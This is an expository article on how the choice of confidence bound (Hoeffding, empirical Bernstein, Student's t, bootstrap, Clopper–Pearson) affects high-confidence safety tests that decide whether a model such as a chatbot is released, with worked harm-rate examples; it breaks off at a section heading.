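# Choosing the confidence bound in a high-confidence safety test: Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, Student's t and the bootstrap

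## How a confidence bound decides whether a model is released

A high-confidence safety test is a statistical check that determines whether a trained machine-learning model is released. The user sets a limit on some undesirable behavior, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful. After training, the algorithm measures that behavior on data not used in training and releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the behavior is at or below the limit. The bound is calculated from a sample and lies above the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The test uses a bound instead of the sample average because a model that exceeds the limit can, by chance, have a sample average below it. The many methods for calculating such a bound differ greatly in how much data they require and in how far the 95% can be trusted.

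Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed the general form of the test for regression, classification and reinforcement learning in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They built on their group's 2015 work, which, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), introduced concentration inequalities as a way to guarantee how well a learned policy performs. A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits how far a sample average can differ from the true mean.

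The more common way to discourage bad behavior is to add a penalty to the training objective, but Thomas and colleagues argued that a penalty alone is not enough. They simulated a hiring problem in which ordinary linear regression overrated one group of applicants and underrated the other, with an average gap of 0.67 on an aptitude scale from −3 to 3. A penalty with a weight of about 4.9 brought the average gap under 0.1. But they found that weight by simulating 1,000 training sets, whereas a user has only one. Even a well-chosen weight can produce a model with no gap on the user's data but a large gap on new applicants.

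### The procedure

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot and wants at most 10% of its answers to a set of difficult prompts to be harmful. For a model θ, the constraint function g(θ) is the true rate of harmful answers minus 0.10, so the model is acceptable if g(θ) ≤ 0 and violates the constraint otherwise. The company also chooses an error level δ, here 0.05, which is the highest probability of releasing a violating model that it will accept. The algorithm then goes through four steps.

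1. It splits the data into candidate data and safety data. Thomas and colleagues put 20% into the first part and 80% into the second in their regression algorithms.
2. It trains on the candidate data, by any method, and settles on a single model, the candidate solution θc.
3. It runs θc on the safety data. Each prompt gives one observation of g: 0.90 if the answer is harmful (1 minus the limit) and −0.10 if it is not. The average of these observations, plus a margin, is the upper bound U.
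4. If U ≤ 0, it returns θc. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 prompts and θc answers 80 of them harmfully. The sample average of g is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, which looks fine. At this sample size, Student's t gives a margin of about 0.015, so U is about −0.005 and the company gets its model. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.04, so U is about 0.02 and the company gets NSF. The outcomes differ only because of the choice of bound, since the model, the data and δ are the same in both cases.

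Training affects how often the algorithm returns a model. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts group behind the method, recommends choosing only among models that seem likely to pass the safety test. The algorithm predicts the test's outcome by computing the same bound on the candidate data, but using the size of the safety data in the formula. These predictions tend to be too optimistic when performance and safety conflict, probably because the model has overfitted the candidate data. To correct for this, the tutorial doubles the margin in the prediction, which it calls a hack, and keeps the ordinary margin in the safety test. A poor prediction can lead to an NSF, but it doesn't affect the guarantee.

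When there are several constraints, each has its own g and δ and must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep a difference between two groups within ±ε, Thomas and colleagues bounded it from above and below and gave each bound half of δ, so the two chances of error add up to at most δ.

### Why the algorithm inherits the guarantee of the bound

Write a(D) for whatever the algorithm outputs when it receives the data D. The promise to the user is

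Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

By convention NSF counts as acceptable, with g(NSF) = 0. The promise can therefore fail in only one way, a false pass: the algorithm returns θc although g(θc) > 0. But the algorithm returns θc only when U ≤ 0. In every false pass, then, U ≤ 0 < g(θc), so the true value lies above its own upper bound. Hence

Pr(false pass) ≤ Pr( g(θc) > U ) ≤ δ,

where the last step holds if U has coverage of at least 1 − δ for the candidate, meaning that U lies at or above g(θc) with at least that probability. Nothing in the argument depends on what sort of model θc is or on how the training went. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the same few lines for language models, with a learned score of harmfulness in the place of the yes-or-no label.

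The last step needs justification because textbook bounds cover the mean of a quantity fixed before seeing the data, whereas θc is chosen using data. Splitting the data solves this. If the candidate data are held fixed, θc is one definite model and the safety data are still a fresh sample, so the textbook bound applies and the chance that g(θc) exceeds U is at most δ. This is true for any candidate data, so it is also true on average over all possible candidate data. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses the same argument in its proof, conditioning on a component trained on a separate split, applying an exact bound, and then averaging.

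The argument fails if the safety data influence the choice of model. If ten models all violate the constraint and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 40% of the time, and an optimizer that searches for a passing model would find it. In general, according to Thomas and colleagues, choosing freely from a set of models can raise the probability of an unsafe choice to as much as δ times the number of models, or to 1 if that is smaller. A team that receives NSF, adjusts its model and tests again on the same safety data has the same problem, even if no optimizer used those data.

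Splitting the data leaves less for both learning and testing. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) point out in *SNPL* that in noisy experiments, a policy that looks good on the learning part often fails on the test part. One alternative is to test every policy on all the data and widen every bound to allow for the number of policies, but this makes the bounds weak when there are many policies. Their method instead limits how strongly the choice of policy can depend on the data.

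Even when the two parts are independent, U needs its coverage at every θ that training might produce, since nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Working well on typical models is not enough, because an optimizer that searches for candidates likely to pass may end up with models for which the bound is too low. For example, a model may fail badly but so rarely that most samples contain no failures.

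The test assumes that the safety data resemble the inputs the model will receive after release, and no choice of bound can correct for a difference between them. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only while the distribution of prompts stays the same, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

### Exact and approximate bounds

A bound is exact if

Pr( g(θ) ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ

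for every sample size and for every distribution that meets some stated, checkable conditions. Other names for the same property are "guaranteed" and "finite-sample". Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality are exact for independent observations from one distribution whose range is known. In the chatbot example the range condition needs no investigation: a label is either 0 or 1, so the range is 1.

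A bound is approximate, or asymptotic, if its coverage only approaches 1 − δ as the sample grows. Student's t is approximate here because its formula would be exact if the observations were normally distributed, but yes-or-no labels are not. No average of finitely many bounded observations is exactly normal, because a normal variable can take any value. The justification for using Student's t is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations with finite variance is approximately normal. The bootstrap is also approximate. It resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, which assumes that the sample represents the population well enough.

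Cho and colleagues apply this distinction to the whole algorithm. Their stronger definition of safety caps the probability of a violation at every sample size n, while the weaker one caps it only as n goes to infinity. They also use the weaker definition because many finite-sample tools are too conservative in practice when samples are large.

A bound that is valid only in the limit may not hold with 500 observations, or even 5,000. The sample size needed for a good approximation depends on the shape of the distribution, which the user does not know. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) tested a bound based on the central limit theorem on simulated losses between 0 and 1, with samples of 100 to 10,000. Unless the sample was large, the bound's coverage sometimes fell short, especially when the true mean was small, as one hopes it will be when the loss measures harm.

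### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues named their framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for each of its constraints, even if it is not the best algorithm that does so. They call it quasi-Seldonian if it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions", such as an appeal to the central limit theorem. An algorithm built around a safety test is therefore Seldonian if its bound is exact and quasi-Seldonian if its bound is approximate. Two of their regression algorithms, NDLR and QNDLR, share the same design except that NDLR uses Hoeffding's inequality and QNDLR uses Student's t.

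The article warns that a designer should not call a t-test algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems with normally distributed averages, when real problems will meet that condition only roughly. By this standard, the language-model method of Chittepu and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian in its main form, because their theorem assumes normality and their test uses Student's t. They acknowledge that the assumption is an approximation and say that Hoeffding's inequality could be used instead if the harm scores are bounded.

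### Two ways to be wrong

The choice of bound trades false passes against another kind of error. An exact bound keeps the probability of a false pass at or below δ. With an approximate bound, that probability may exceed δ by an amount the user cannot determine from the data, and people disagree about whether this is tolerable.

The other error is to reject a safe model because there is too little data. An exact bound has to hold for the worst distribution that its conditions permit, so its margin is usually wider than the actual distribution requires. Thomas and colleagues concede that every Seldonian algorithm might need an impractical amount of data for some problems, which is why they introduced quasi-Seldonian algorithms. For Hoeffding's inequality, and very nearly for Student's t, the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. If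 one bound's margin is three times as wide as another's on the same sample, the wider bound needs about nine times the data to match the narrower one.

The harm from an NSF depends on what the user can fall back on. A company with an older chatbot can keep using it, but Thomas and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit applications that require a new decision, where NSF is not an option. They also note that an algorithm that always returns NSF is trivially Seldonian. A record of no false passes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the algorithm returned a solution and how many of its candidates violated the constraint, because even a worthless bound will pass no unsafe candidates if training produces only safe ones.

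### What the error level is a probability of

In the chatbot example, the model may answer harmfully at most 10% of the time. The 5% applies to the algorithm that returns the model. If the whole process is repeated many times with fresh data, then in at most 5% of repetitions may the algorithm return a model that breaks the 10% limit.

A given model has one true rate of harmful answers, which is either within the limit or not, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that the released model has a 95% probability of being safe. In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, only the data set is random, so the probability that a particular solution is safe is necessarily 0 or 1. UMass also notes that the constraint applies to the algorithm the designer builds, not to any candidate the algorithm considers.

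δ also does not limit the share of bad models among those released. Suppose 1,000 companies each run the procedure once with δ = 0.05. In 900 runs, training produces a model just over the limit, and the test passes 5% of these, or 45. In the other 100 runs, the model is safe, and the test passes 60. The guarantee holds, because only 4.5% of the 1,000 runs end in a false pass. But 45 of the 105 released models, about 43%, violate the constraint.

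## One harm-rate test computed with five bounds

Suppose the company in the earlier example retrains its chatbot and lowers the limit to 5%. It keeps δ at 0.05 and again holds back 1,000 prompts as safety data. The new candidate gives harmful answers to 20 of them (2%). The test returns NSF with Hoeffding's inequality, but it returns the new model with the empirical Bernstein inequality, Student's t, the bootstrap or an exact binomial bound. The example is invented, and all the figures computed for it are original calculations, not published results.

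Let p be the true share of prompts that the model answers harmfully, and p̂ = 0.02 the share in the sample. Since g = p − 0.05, the upper bound on g is at or below zero exactly when the upper bound on p is at or below 0.05. The sample rate is 0.03 below that limit, so the model passes if the margin added to p̂ is no more than 0.03.

### Hoeffding's inequality

For n independent observations with range R, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

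R √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1963. Its only conditions are independence and a known range.

An upper bound fails when the sample average falls too far below the true mean, and the formula comes from limiting the probability of that event. Scott and Zimmer (2014), in their lecture notes *Hoeffding's Inequality*, derive it from the expected value of an exponential. For the chatbot, where Xᵢ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the argument has four steps.

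1. Start from Markov's inequality: if a quantity U is never negative, then Pr(U ≥ t) ≤ E[U]/t, where E stands for the expected value. For example, if the average income in a town is 50,000, at most a tenth of the residents can earn 500,000 or more.
2. Apply it to an exponential. For any s > 0, the event p − p̂ ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(sn(p − p̂)) ≥ exp(snε), so Pr(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(sn(p − p̂))]. Because the answers are independent, the expected value on the right is a product of n factors, E[exp(s(p − Xᵢ))].
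3. Limit each factor. Hoeffding's lemma states that if a variable V has mean zero and range R, then E[exp(sV)] ≤ exp(s²R²/8).
4. Choose the best s. The probability is now at most exp(−snε + ns²R²/8) for every positive s. This is smallest at s = 4ε/R², where it equals exp(−2nε²/R²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin.

Hoeffding's margin is so wide because the lemma allows for the largest variance possible for a variable with V's range. Sutherland (2024), in *Concentration Inequalities*, proves the lemma by rescaling V to lie between 0 and 1 and comparing it with a yes-or-no variable of the same mean. The yes-or-no variable has the largest expected exponential of any variable with that mean and range. The second derivative of the logarithm of its expected exponential has the form q(1 − q), with q between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives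 the lemma's s²/8 from this bound. A fair coin has variance 1/4, the maximum for range 1, so the margin is wide enough for a model that harms half the time, even if the sample contains very little harm.

In the example, R = 1 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the margin is √(3.00/2,000) ≈ 0.0387. The upper bound on the harm rate is 0.0587, and the model fails the test.

The margin falls to 0.03 when n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.03²), or about 1,665. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the company would need 665 more prompts to release the same model.

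### The empirical Bernstein inequality

A harm rate of 2% has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, less than a tenth of the fair coin's 0.25. Bennett's inequality, an older result that Hoeffding also discussed, takes advantage of this. For observations between 0 and 1 with true variance V, its margin is

√( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n).

If the company knew that V was 0.0196, the margin would be 0.0118. But V depends on p, and the company is running the test because it doesn't know p. Scott and Zimmer also note that some bounds of this type are tighter because they include the variance, but can't be computed when the variance is unknown.

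Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the true variance with the sample variance V̂, the sum of squared deviations from the sample average divided by n − 1. Their margin is

√( 2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The square root is the variance term, which has the same form as in Bennett's inequality and shrinks as 1/√n. The remainder is the range term, which doesn't depend on V̂ and shrinks as 1/n. For observations with range R instead of 1, the range term is R times as large.

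The odd constant 7/3 comes from the proof. The sample variance can be too low by chance, so Maurer and Pontil first bound the error in it. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation is at most

√V̂ + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ).

The final margin relies on both this statement and Bennett's inequality, and either can fail. Allowing each to fail with probability δ/2 replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), written L below. Putting the larger standard deviation into Bennett's inequality adds at most 2L/(n − 1) to the variance term, and the remainder in Bennett's inequality adds at most L/(3(n − 1)). These two bounds sum to the range term, 7L/(3(n − 1)), so six sevenths of it is an allowance for not knowing the variance.

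With 20 harms in 1,000, V̂ is 0.0196 and L = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. The variance term is 0.0120 and the range term is 0.0086, which add up to a margin of 0.0206. The upper bound is 0.0406, so the model passes.

The empirical Bernstein bound holds under the same conditions as Hoeffding's inequality. Maurer and Pontil's proof doesn't require the observations to have the same distribution. A company could therefore combine, say, 500 medical prompts and 500 legal prompts with different harm rates and get a bound on the average of the two rates.

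### Student's t

The safety test in the UMass tutorial uses the margin

t(1−δ, n−1) · σ̂ / √n,

where σ̂ = √V̂ is the sample standard deviation and t(1−δ, n−1) is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The statisticians Lai and Shao trace this distribution to a 1908 paper, *On the probable error of a mean*, by William Gosset, who wrote under the name Student.

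The formula does not use the range of the data. In the example, σ̂ is 0.140, the quantile is 1.646 and the margin is 0.0073, so the upper bound is 0.0273 and the model passes easily.

The tutorial assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. For independent observations, this is as strong as assuming that each observation is normal, because by a theorem of Harald Cramér their average is exactly normal only if every one of them is. For the bound to be exact, the sample average and the sample standard deviation must also be independent, which is true for normal observations. Harm labels meet neither condition, so only the central limit theorem supports the bound. The t-distribution allows for the uncertainty in σ̂ when the data are normal, but with 999 degrees of freedom this raises the quantile only from 1.645 to 1.646.

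For yes-or-no labels, the average and the standard deviation are not independent, which makes the bound too low. A sample with unusually few harms also has an unusually small σ̂, so the margin is too narrow when the average is too low. Suppose the true harm rate is slightly above 5%, but by chance only 39 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. The sample standard deviation is 0.194, which gives an upper bound of 0.0491, so the model passes when it should fail. With the true standard deviation of 0.218, the bound would have been 0.0503 and the model would have failed.

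At this sample size the t bound is nearly the same as the upper end of the Wald interval, which is the sample rate plus or minus a normal quantile times the rate's estimated standard error. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic, more persistently so than statisticians had appreciated, and that the textbook rules for when it is safe to use "cannot be trusted." Its coverage is least reliable when harms are so rare that the sample contains few or none.

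### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap has no formula for the margin. The company instead resamples its data in four steps.

1. Draw 1,000 labels at random from the 1,000 in the safety data, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some labels will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the share of harmful answers in this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000.
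4. Sort the results and take the 95th percentile as the upper bound.

Simulation is usually the only practical way to compute the bootstrap bound. With yes-or-no labels, however, it can be calculated directly, because each draw has a 2% chance of being a harm and so the number of harms in a resample follows a binomial distribution. That number is 27 or fewer in 94.93% of resamples and 28 or fewer in 96.7%. The 95th percentile is therefore 28 harms, which makes the upper bound 0.028 and the margin 0.008. A simulation could easily return 0.027 instead, because 10,000 resamples are too few to reliably distinguish 94.93% from 95%. The normal approximation to the same distribution gives 0.0273, the same as Student's t to four decimal places.

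The bootstrap doesn't require normality, but it does require resampled averages to vary around the sample average in the same way as sample averages vary around the true mean. With a sample rate of 2%, the resamples show how much the average would vary if the true rate were 2%. If the true rate is 5% and the sample rate was low by chance, the average varies more than the resamples show. A refinement called BCa corrects the percentile for bias and skewness, but the bound is still approximate.

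### The exact binomial bound

Yes-or-no outcomes require no approximation. If the company draws its prompts independently, the number of harms in 1,000 answers follows a binomial distribution with one unknown, p. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial*, used this distribution to set limits for a proportion and supplied charts for finding them. Software now computes the limits directly.

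The upper bound U for k harms is the rate at which k or fewer harms would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (n choose i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

Equivalently, U is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 20 harms in 1,000, U is 0.0289. A model with a true harm rate of 2.89% would produce 20 or fewer harms in 5% of samples, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often.

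The bound is at or above the true rate p with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every p. It falls below p only if the observed count k is so low that, at rate p, a count of k or fewer has probability under δ. All such counts together also have probability under δ.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as by far the most widely used exact interval, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals. It also argues that exactness makes particular sense for binomial data because the binomial distribution often describes them accurately, whereas a model of continuous data is usually only an approximation. For a chatbot, the weak point of the binomial model is its assumption that outcomes are independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 20 rewordings each of 50 questions, the harms would cluster and the binomial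 distribution would understate how much the count varies. None of the other bounds would be valid on such data either.

Hoeffding's upper bound is never lower than Clopper and Pearson's. Both depend on the probability of seeing k or fewer harms at a given harm rate. Clopper and Pearson's method calculates this probability, while Hoeffding's inequality replaces it with a value at least as large. For a company with independent yes-or-no labels, the only advantage of Hoeffding's inequality is therefore its simpler formula.

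In this example, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is only 0.0016 above the approximate t bound. But the exact binomial calculation doesn't apply if the company scores harm on a continuous scale or weights its observations. The company must then choose between approximate bounds and general exact ones, such as Hoeffding's or Maurer and Pontil's. Newer exact bounds can be considerably tighter than these two.

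### What each margin depends on

**Range.** Suppose the company scores a dangerous answer as 2 and any other harmful answer as 1, and keeps the limit on the average score at 0.05. No answer in the sample is dangerous, so the data are still 20 ones and 980 zeros, but the range of possible scores is now 2. Hoeffding's margin doubles to 0.077. The empirical Bernstein margin rises only from 0.0206 to 0.0293, because only its range term doubles, and the model still passes with an upper bound of 0.0493. The range affects Hoeffding's margin more because Hoeffding's formula divides it by √n, while the empirical Bernstein formula divides it by n, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) explain in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. The margins of Student's t and the bootstrap don't change, since they depend only on scores that occurred. This keeps them small, but it also means that they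 make no allowance for dangerous answers that the sample happens not to contain.

**Variance.** Hoeffding's margin is the same for every model. Maurer and Pontil consider this a drawback because it gives a "uniformly blurred view" of the available models. They note that for large n and a range of 1, Bennett's margin is about 2√V times Hoeffding's, or 0.28 times at a harm rate of 2%. The variance term of the empirical Bernstein margin and the whole t margin are also proportional to the standard deviation. So with graded harm scores, a company using one of these bounds can improve a model's chances of passing by making its scores less variable, even if their average stays the same.

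The empirical Bernstein margin can be wider than Hoeffding's, because its range term is large in small samples and it has ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's has ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.05 and an observed harm rate of 2%, it is wider until the sample reaches about 107 observations. With 1,000 observations, it is wider if the observed rate is between about 14% and 86%. If the rate is between about 28% and 72%, it is wider at every sample size, because the variance is then so close to its maximum that estimating it gains little.

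**Sample size.** If the observed rate stays at 2%, going from 100 to 10,000 observations cuts Hoeffding's margin from 0.122 to 0.012, a factor of 10. The empirical Bernstein margin falls from 0.125 to 0.0047, a factor of 27, because its range term almost disappears. Even in very large samples, though, it is about 1.65 times as wide as the Student's t margin. Empirical Bernstein therefore needs about 2.7 times as much data as Student's t for the same margin, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 28 times as much at this harm rate.

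If 2% of the observations were harms, the model would pass with about 600 observations using the empirical Bernstein inequality, compared with 1,665 using Hoeffding's. With Student's t, it would pass with only about 60. But 2% of 60 is roughly one harm, far too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

**Error level.** A stricter δ widens the margin relatively little with any of these formulas. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens Hoeffding's margin by 24%, the empirical Bernstein margin by 30% and the t margin by 42%. This slow growth is an advantage of working with exponentials. Sutherland compares the exponential argument with Chebyshev's inequality, which applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation and has a margin proportional to 1/√δ. At δ = 0.0001, Chebyshev's margin is 100 standard errors, whereas the exponential argument for a normal variable gives a margin of 4.3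 standard errors.

Because both margins grow slowly as δ shrinks, the company could also test several models on the same safety data. Maurer and Pontil extend both exact bounds to a finite set of models by dividing δ by the number of models. With ten candidates, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.0515 and the empirical Bernstein margin 0.0293. A candidate with 20 harms in 1,000 would still pass the empirical Bernstein test, and the guarantee would hold whichever passing candidate the company chose.

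### What the same tests do on other samples

With n and the limit fixed, each bound sets the maximum number of harms a model can have and still pass. The maximum is 11 harms in 1,000 for Hoeffding's inequality and 40 for the percentile bootstrap, computed without simulation error. The binomial distribution then gives the probability that a model with any particular true harm rate will pass, so we can calculate how often each test makes mistakes, which a single sample can't show.

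If a model's true harm rate is barely above 5%, releasing it would be a false pass. The company allowed a 5% chance of this. Student's t passes the model in 6.0% of samples and the bootstrap in 8.1%, so both exceed δ, but not by much. The Clopper–Pearson test passes it in 4.3%. It can't get closer to 5% because harms come in whole numbers, and allowing one more would raise the figure to 6.0%. The empirical Bernstein test passes it in about 0.02% of samples, and Hoeffding's test in fewer than one in a billion.

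If a model's true rate is 2%, the company would like to release it. The empirical Bernstein test passes such a model 95% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson, t and bootstrap tests pass it practically always. Hoeffding's test passes it in only about 2% of samples. The NSF in the example was therefore almost certain from the start, and the company would have learned very little about the model from it.

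| Bound | Main assumption, besides independence | Margin | Upper bound | Verdict | Most harms that pass | Chance of passing if true rate is just over 5% | Chance of passing if true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | 0.0387 | 0.0587 | NSF | 11 | Under 1 in a billion | 2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | 0.0206 | 0.0406 | Pass | 27 | 0.02% | 95% |
| Student's t | Nearly normal average | 0.0073 | 0.0273 | Pass | 39 | 6.0% | Over 99.9% |
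| Percentile bootstrap | Resamples vary as real samples do | 0.0080 | 0.0280 | Pass | 40 | 8.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Yes-or-no labels with one common rate | 0.0089 | 0.0289 | Pass | 38 | 4.3% | Over 99.9% |

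## Rare harms that the safety data may not contain

In the chatbot example, with 1,000 prompts and a limit of 5%, Student's t and the bootstrap passed a violating model only slightly more often than the allowed 5%. They do much worse when harms are so rare, or the sample so small, that the safety data may contain no harmful answer. The cases below are invented, and figures without a named source are original calculations.

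### A small sample with no harms

Suppose a company has only 30 test prompts, perhaps because an expert has to grade every answer. The limit on the harm rate is 5% and δ is 0.05. The model's true harm rate is 6%, so the test should reject it. The sample is large enough for Student's t by the usual advice, which *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller, 2019) gives as at least 30 observations unless the population is roughly normal.

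If 6% of a model's answers are harmful, the chance that 30 independent answers include no harmful one is 0.94³⁰, or 15.6%. Every observation in such a sample is 0, so the sample mean and standard deviation are both 0. The t margin is a multiple of the standard deviation, so the t upper bound on the harm rate is 0 too. The bootstrap bound is also 0 because every resample contains only zeros, so both tests return the model.

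With one harmful answer in the sample, the t bound is 9% and the percentile bootstrap bound is 10%. Both are above the 5% limit, so the model fails. It therefore passes only when the sample contains no harmful answers, and these false passes occur about three times as often as the company allowed. A model barely over the limit would pass 21.5% of the time.

On the same 30 harmless answers, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 9.5%, Hoeffding's is 22% and the empirical Bernstein bound is 30%. With only 30 prompts, no model can pass any of these tests, however good it is. The Clopper–Pearson test needs at least 59 prompts, a minimum the company can calculate before it trains a model.

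Adding data doesn't steadily reduce the t-test's error rate. The 6% model passes in 3.8% of samples with 53 prompts, but in 15.7% of samples with 54. The rate jumps because samples with exactly one harmful answer also pass from n = 54 onward. For such a sample, the t bound is (1 + t)/n, where t is the quantile in the margin formula, and at n = 54 this falls just below 5%.

Samples with no events are common in published evaluations of language models. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), on how language models intervene to protect people, has 30 responses for each combination of model and condition, and some behaviors never occur in some combinations. The normal approximation would give those rates an interval of zero width. The article uses the Wilson score interval, which calculates the variance at each possible true rate instead of at the observed one. For zero events in 30 responses, this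 interval runs from 0 to 11.4%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval, noting that the normal approximation collapses to a point at zero, "implying certainty simply because no events were observed."

### Certifying a limit of one in a thousand

A sample of 1,000 can fail in the same way. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the model's true harm rate is 0.15%. The chance of seeing no harms in 1,000 answers is 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰, or 22%, and in each of those samples Student's t and the bootstrap return the model. The earlier chatbot test also used 1,000 prompts, but its limit was 5%, so a model at the limit would produce 50 harms on average, compared with one here.

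The next table gives the number of answers, all harmless, that a test needs before it can return a model at δ = 0.05.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 174 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 862 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,609 | 1,497,867 |

The exact binomial figure is the smallest n for which a model whose harm rate equals the limit has at most a 5% chance of producing no harms, which is about 3 divided by the limit. With no harms, the variance term of the empirical Bernstein margin is zero, leaving only the range term, which shrinks as 1/n. The required n is therefore also proportional to 1 over the limit, but is nearly three times the binomial figure. Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as 1/√n, so a limit ten times stricter requires a hundred times as much data. At any limit, Student's t requires only two harmless answers, the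 smallest sample that has a standard deviation, and the bootstrap requires only one.

These are minimum requirements, and a good model may still fail to meet them. A model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the strictest limit in the table, has only a 22% chance of giving 2,995 harmless answers in a row. A company that wants such a model to pass the test reliably needs a larger sample, in which the test can tolerate a few harms.

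### Why skewness makes an upper t bound fail

The zero-harm sample is an extreme case of a more general problem. Harm data usually have positive skewness, with most observations zero and a few large. For a variable X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the skewness is γ = E[(X − μ)³]/σ³. Yes-or-no labels with harm rate p have skewness (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 4 when p is 5% and about 32 when p is 0.1%.

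Let X̄ be the sample average, s the sample standard deviation and μ the true mean. The studentized mean T = (X̄ − μ)/(s/√n) follows Student's t-distribution when the data are normal. An upper bound X̄ + zs/√n lies below μ exactly when T < −z, and a lower bound X̄ − zs/√n lies above μ exactly when T > z. If T were normal and z its 1 − δ quantile, each error would have probability δ.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the first-order Edgeworth approximation, which corrects the central limit theorem for skewness:

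Pr(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6√n).

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. The remaining error shrinks as 1/n.

1. Standardize the sample average with the true σ. The result has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and skewness γ/√n, so it leans slightly the same way as the data.
2. Replace σ with s. In skewed data, X̄ and s² have covariance γσ³/n, so a low average tends to come with a low standard deviation, as it did for the chatbot. Dividing by an s that is too small stretches the lower tail of T. To first order, T has mean −γ/(2√n) and skewness −2γ/√n. It is twice as skewed as the sample average, in the opposite direction.
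3. For a nearly normal variable with standard deviation 1, small mean m and small skewness k, the approximation is Φ(x) − [m + k(x² − 1)/6]φ(x). Inserting the values from step 2 gives Hesterberg's formula.
4. Set x = −z for the upper bound and x = z for the lower one:

Pr(upper bound too low) ≈ δ + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

Pr(lower bound too high) ≈ δ − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

So with positive skewness, the upper bound errs with probability above δ and the lower bound with probability below δ. The difference is proportional to γ/√n, and at δ = 0.05 it is about 0.11γ/√n. This happens entirely because the formula uses an estimated standard deviation. With the true σ, the skewness term would have the opposite sign, and the upper bound would err with probability slightly below δ.

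For a chatbot just over the 5% limit, tested on 1,000 prompts, the formula predicts an error rate of 6.4%, close to the exact 6.0%. It is less accurate for the two zero-harm cases, where it predicts 12.5% instead of 15.6% and 14% instead of 22%. The formula assumes continuous data, but harms come in whole numbers, and the terms it leaves out are large when a sample is expected to contain only one or two harms.

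For rare harms, γ/√n is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of harms, so 1,000 prompts are nearly enough at a limit of 5% and far too few at 0.1%. By the same formula, keeping the t-test's error below 5.5% takes about 8,300 observations for a model whose harm rate is at a 5% limit and about 480,000 for one at a 0.1% limit. Hesterberg does a similar calculation for exponentially distributed data, which have a skewness of only 2, and concludes that the usual rule of 30 observations falls far short. For each side of a 95% interval to miss between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time, the formula requires 4,578 observations, and his simulations suggest about 5,000.

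Experience with t-tests in one field may not justify using them in another, because the error can run in the opposite direction. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compute lower bounds on a new policy's performance from data with a long upper tail. They warn that Student's t can be too conservative for such data, and in a simulation with gamma-distributed data its bound was wrong less often than allowed. An upper bound on harm, computed with Student's t from data of the same shape, is wrong more often than allowed.

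Coverage figures for two-sided intervals can also hide it, because the excess errors on one side and the shortfall on the other cancel to first order. Hesterberg therefore insists that the error rate be correct on each side, arguing that almost all statistical findings are one-sided in practice.

### How far the bootstrap corrects for skewness

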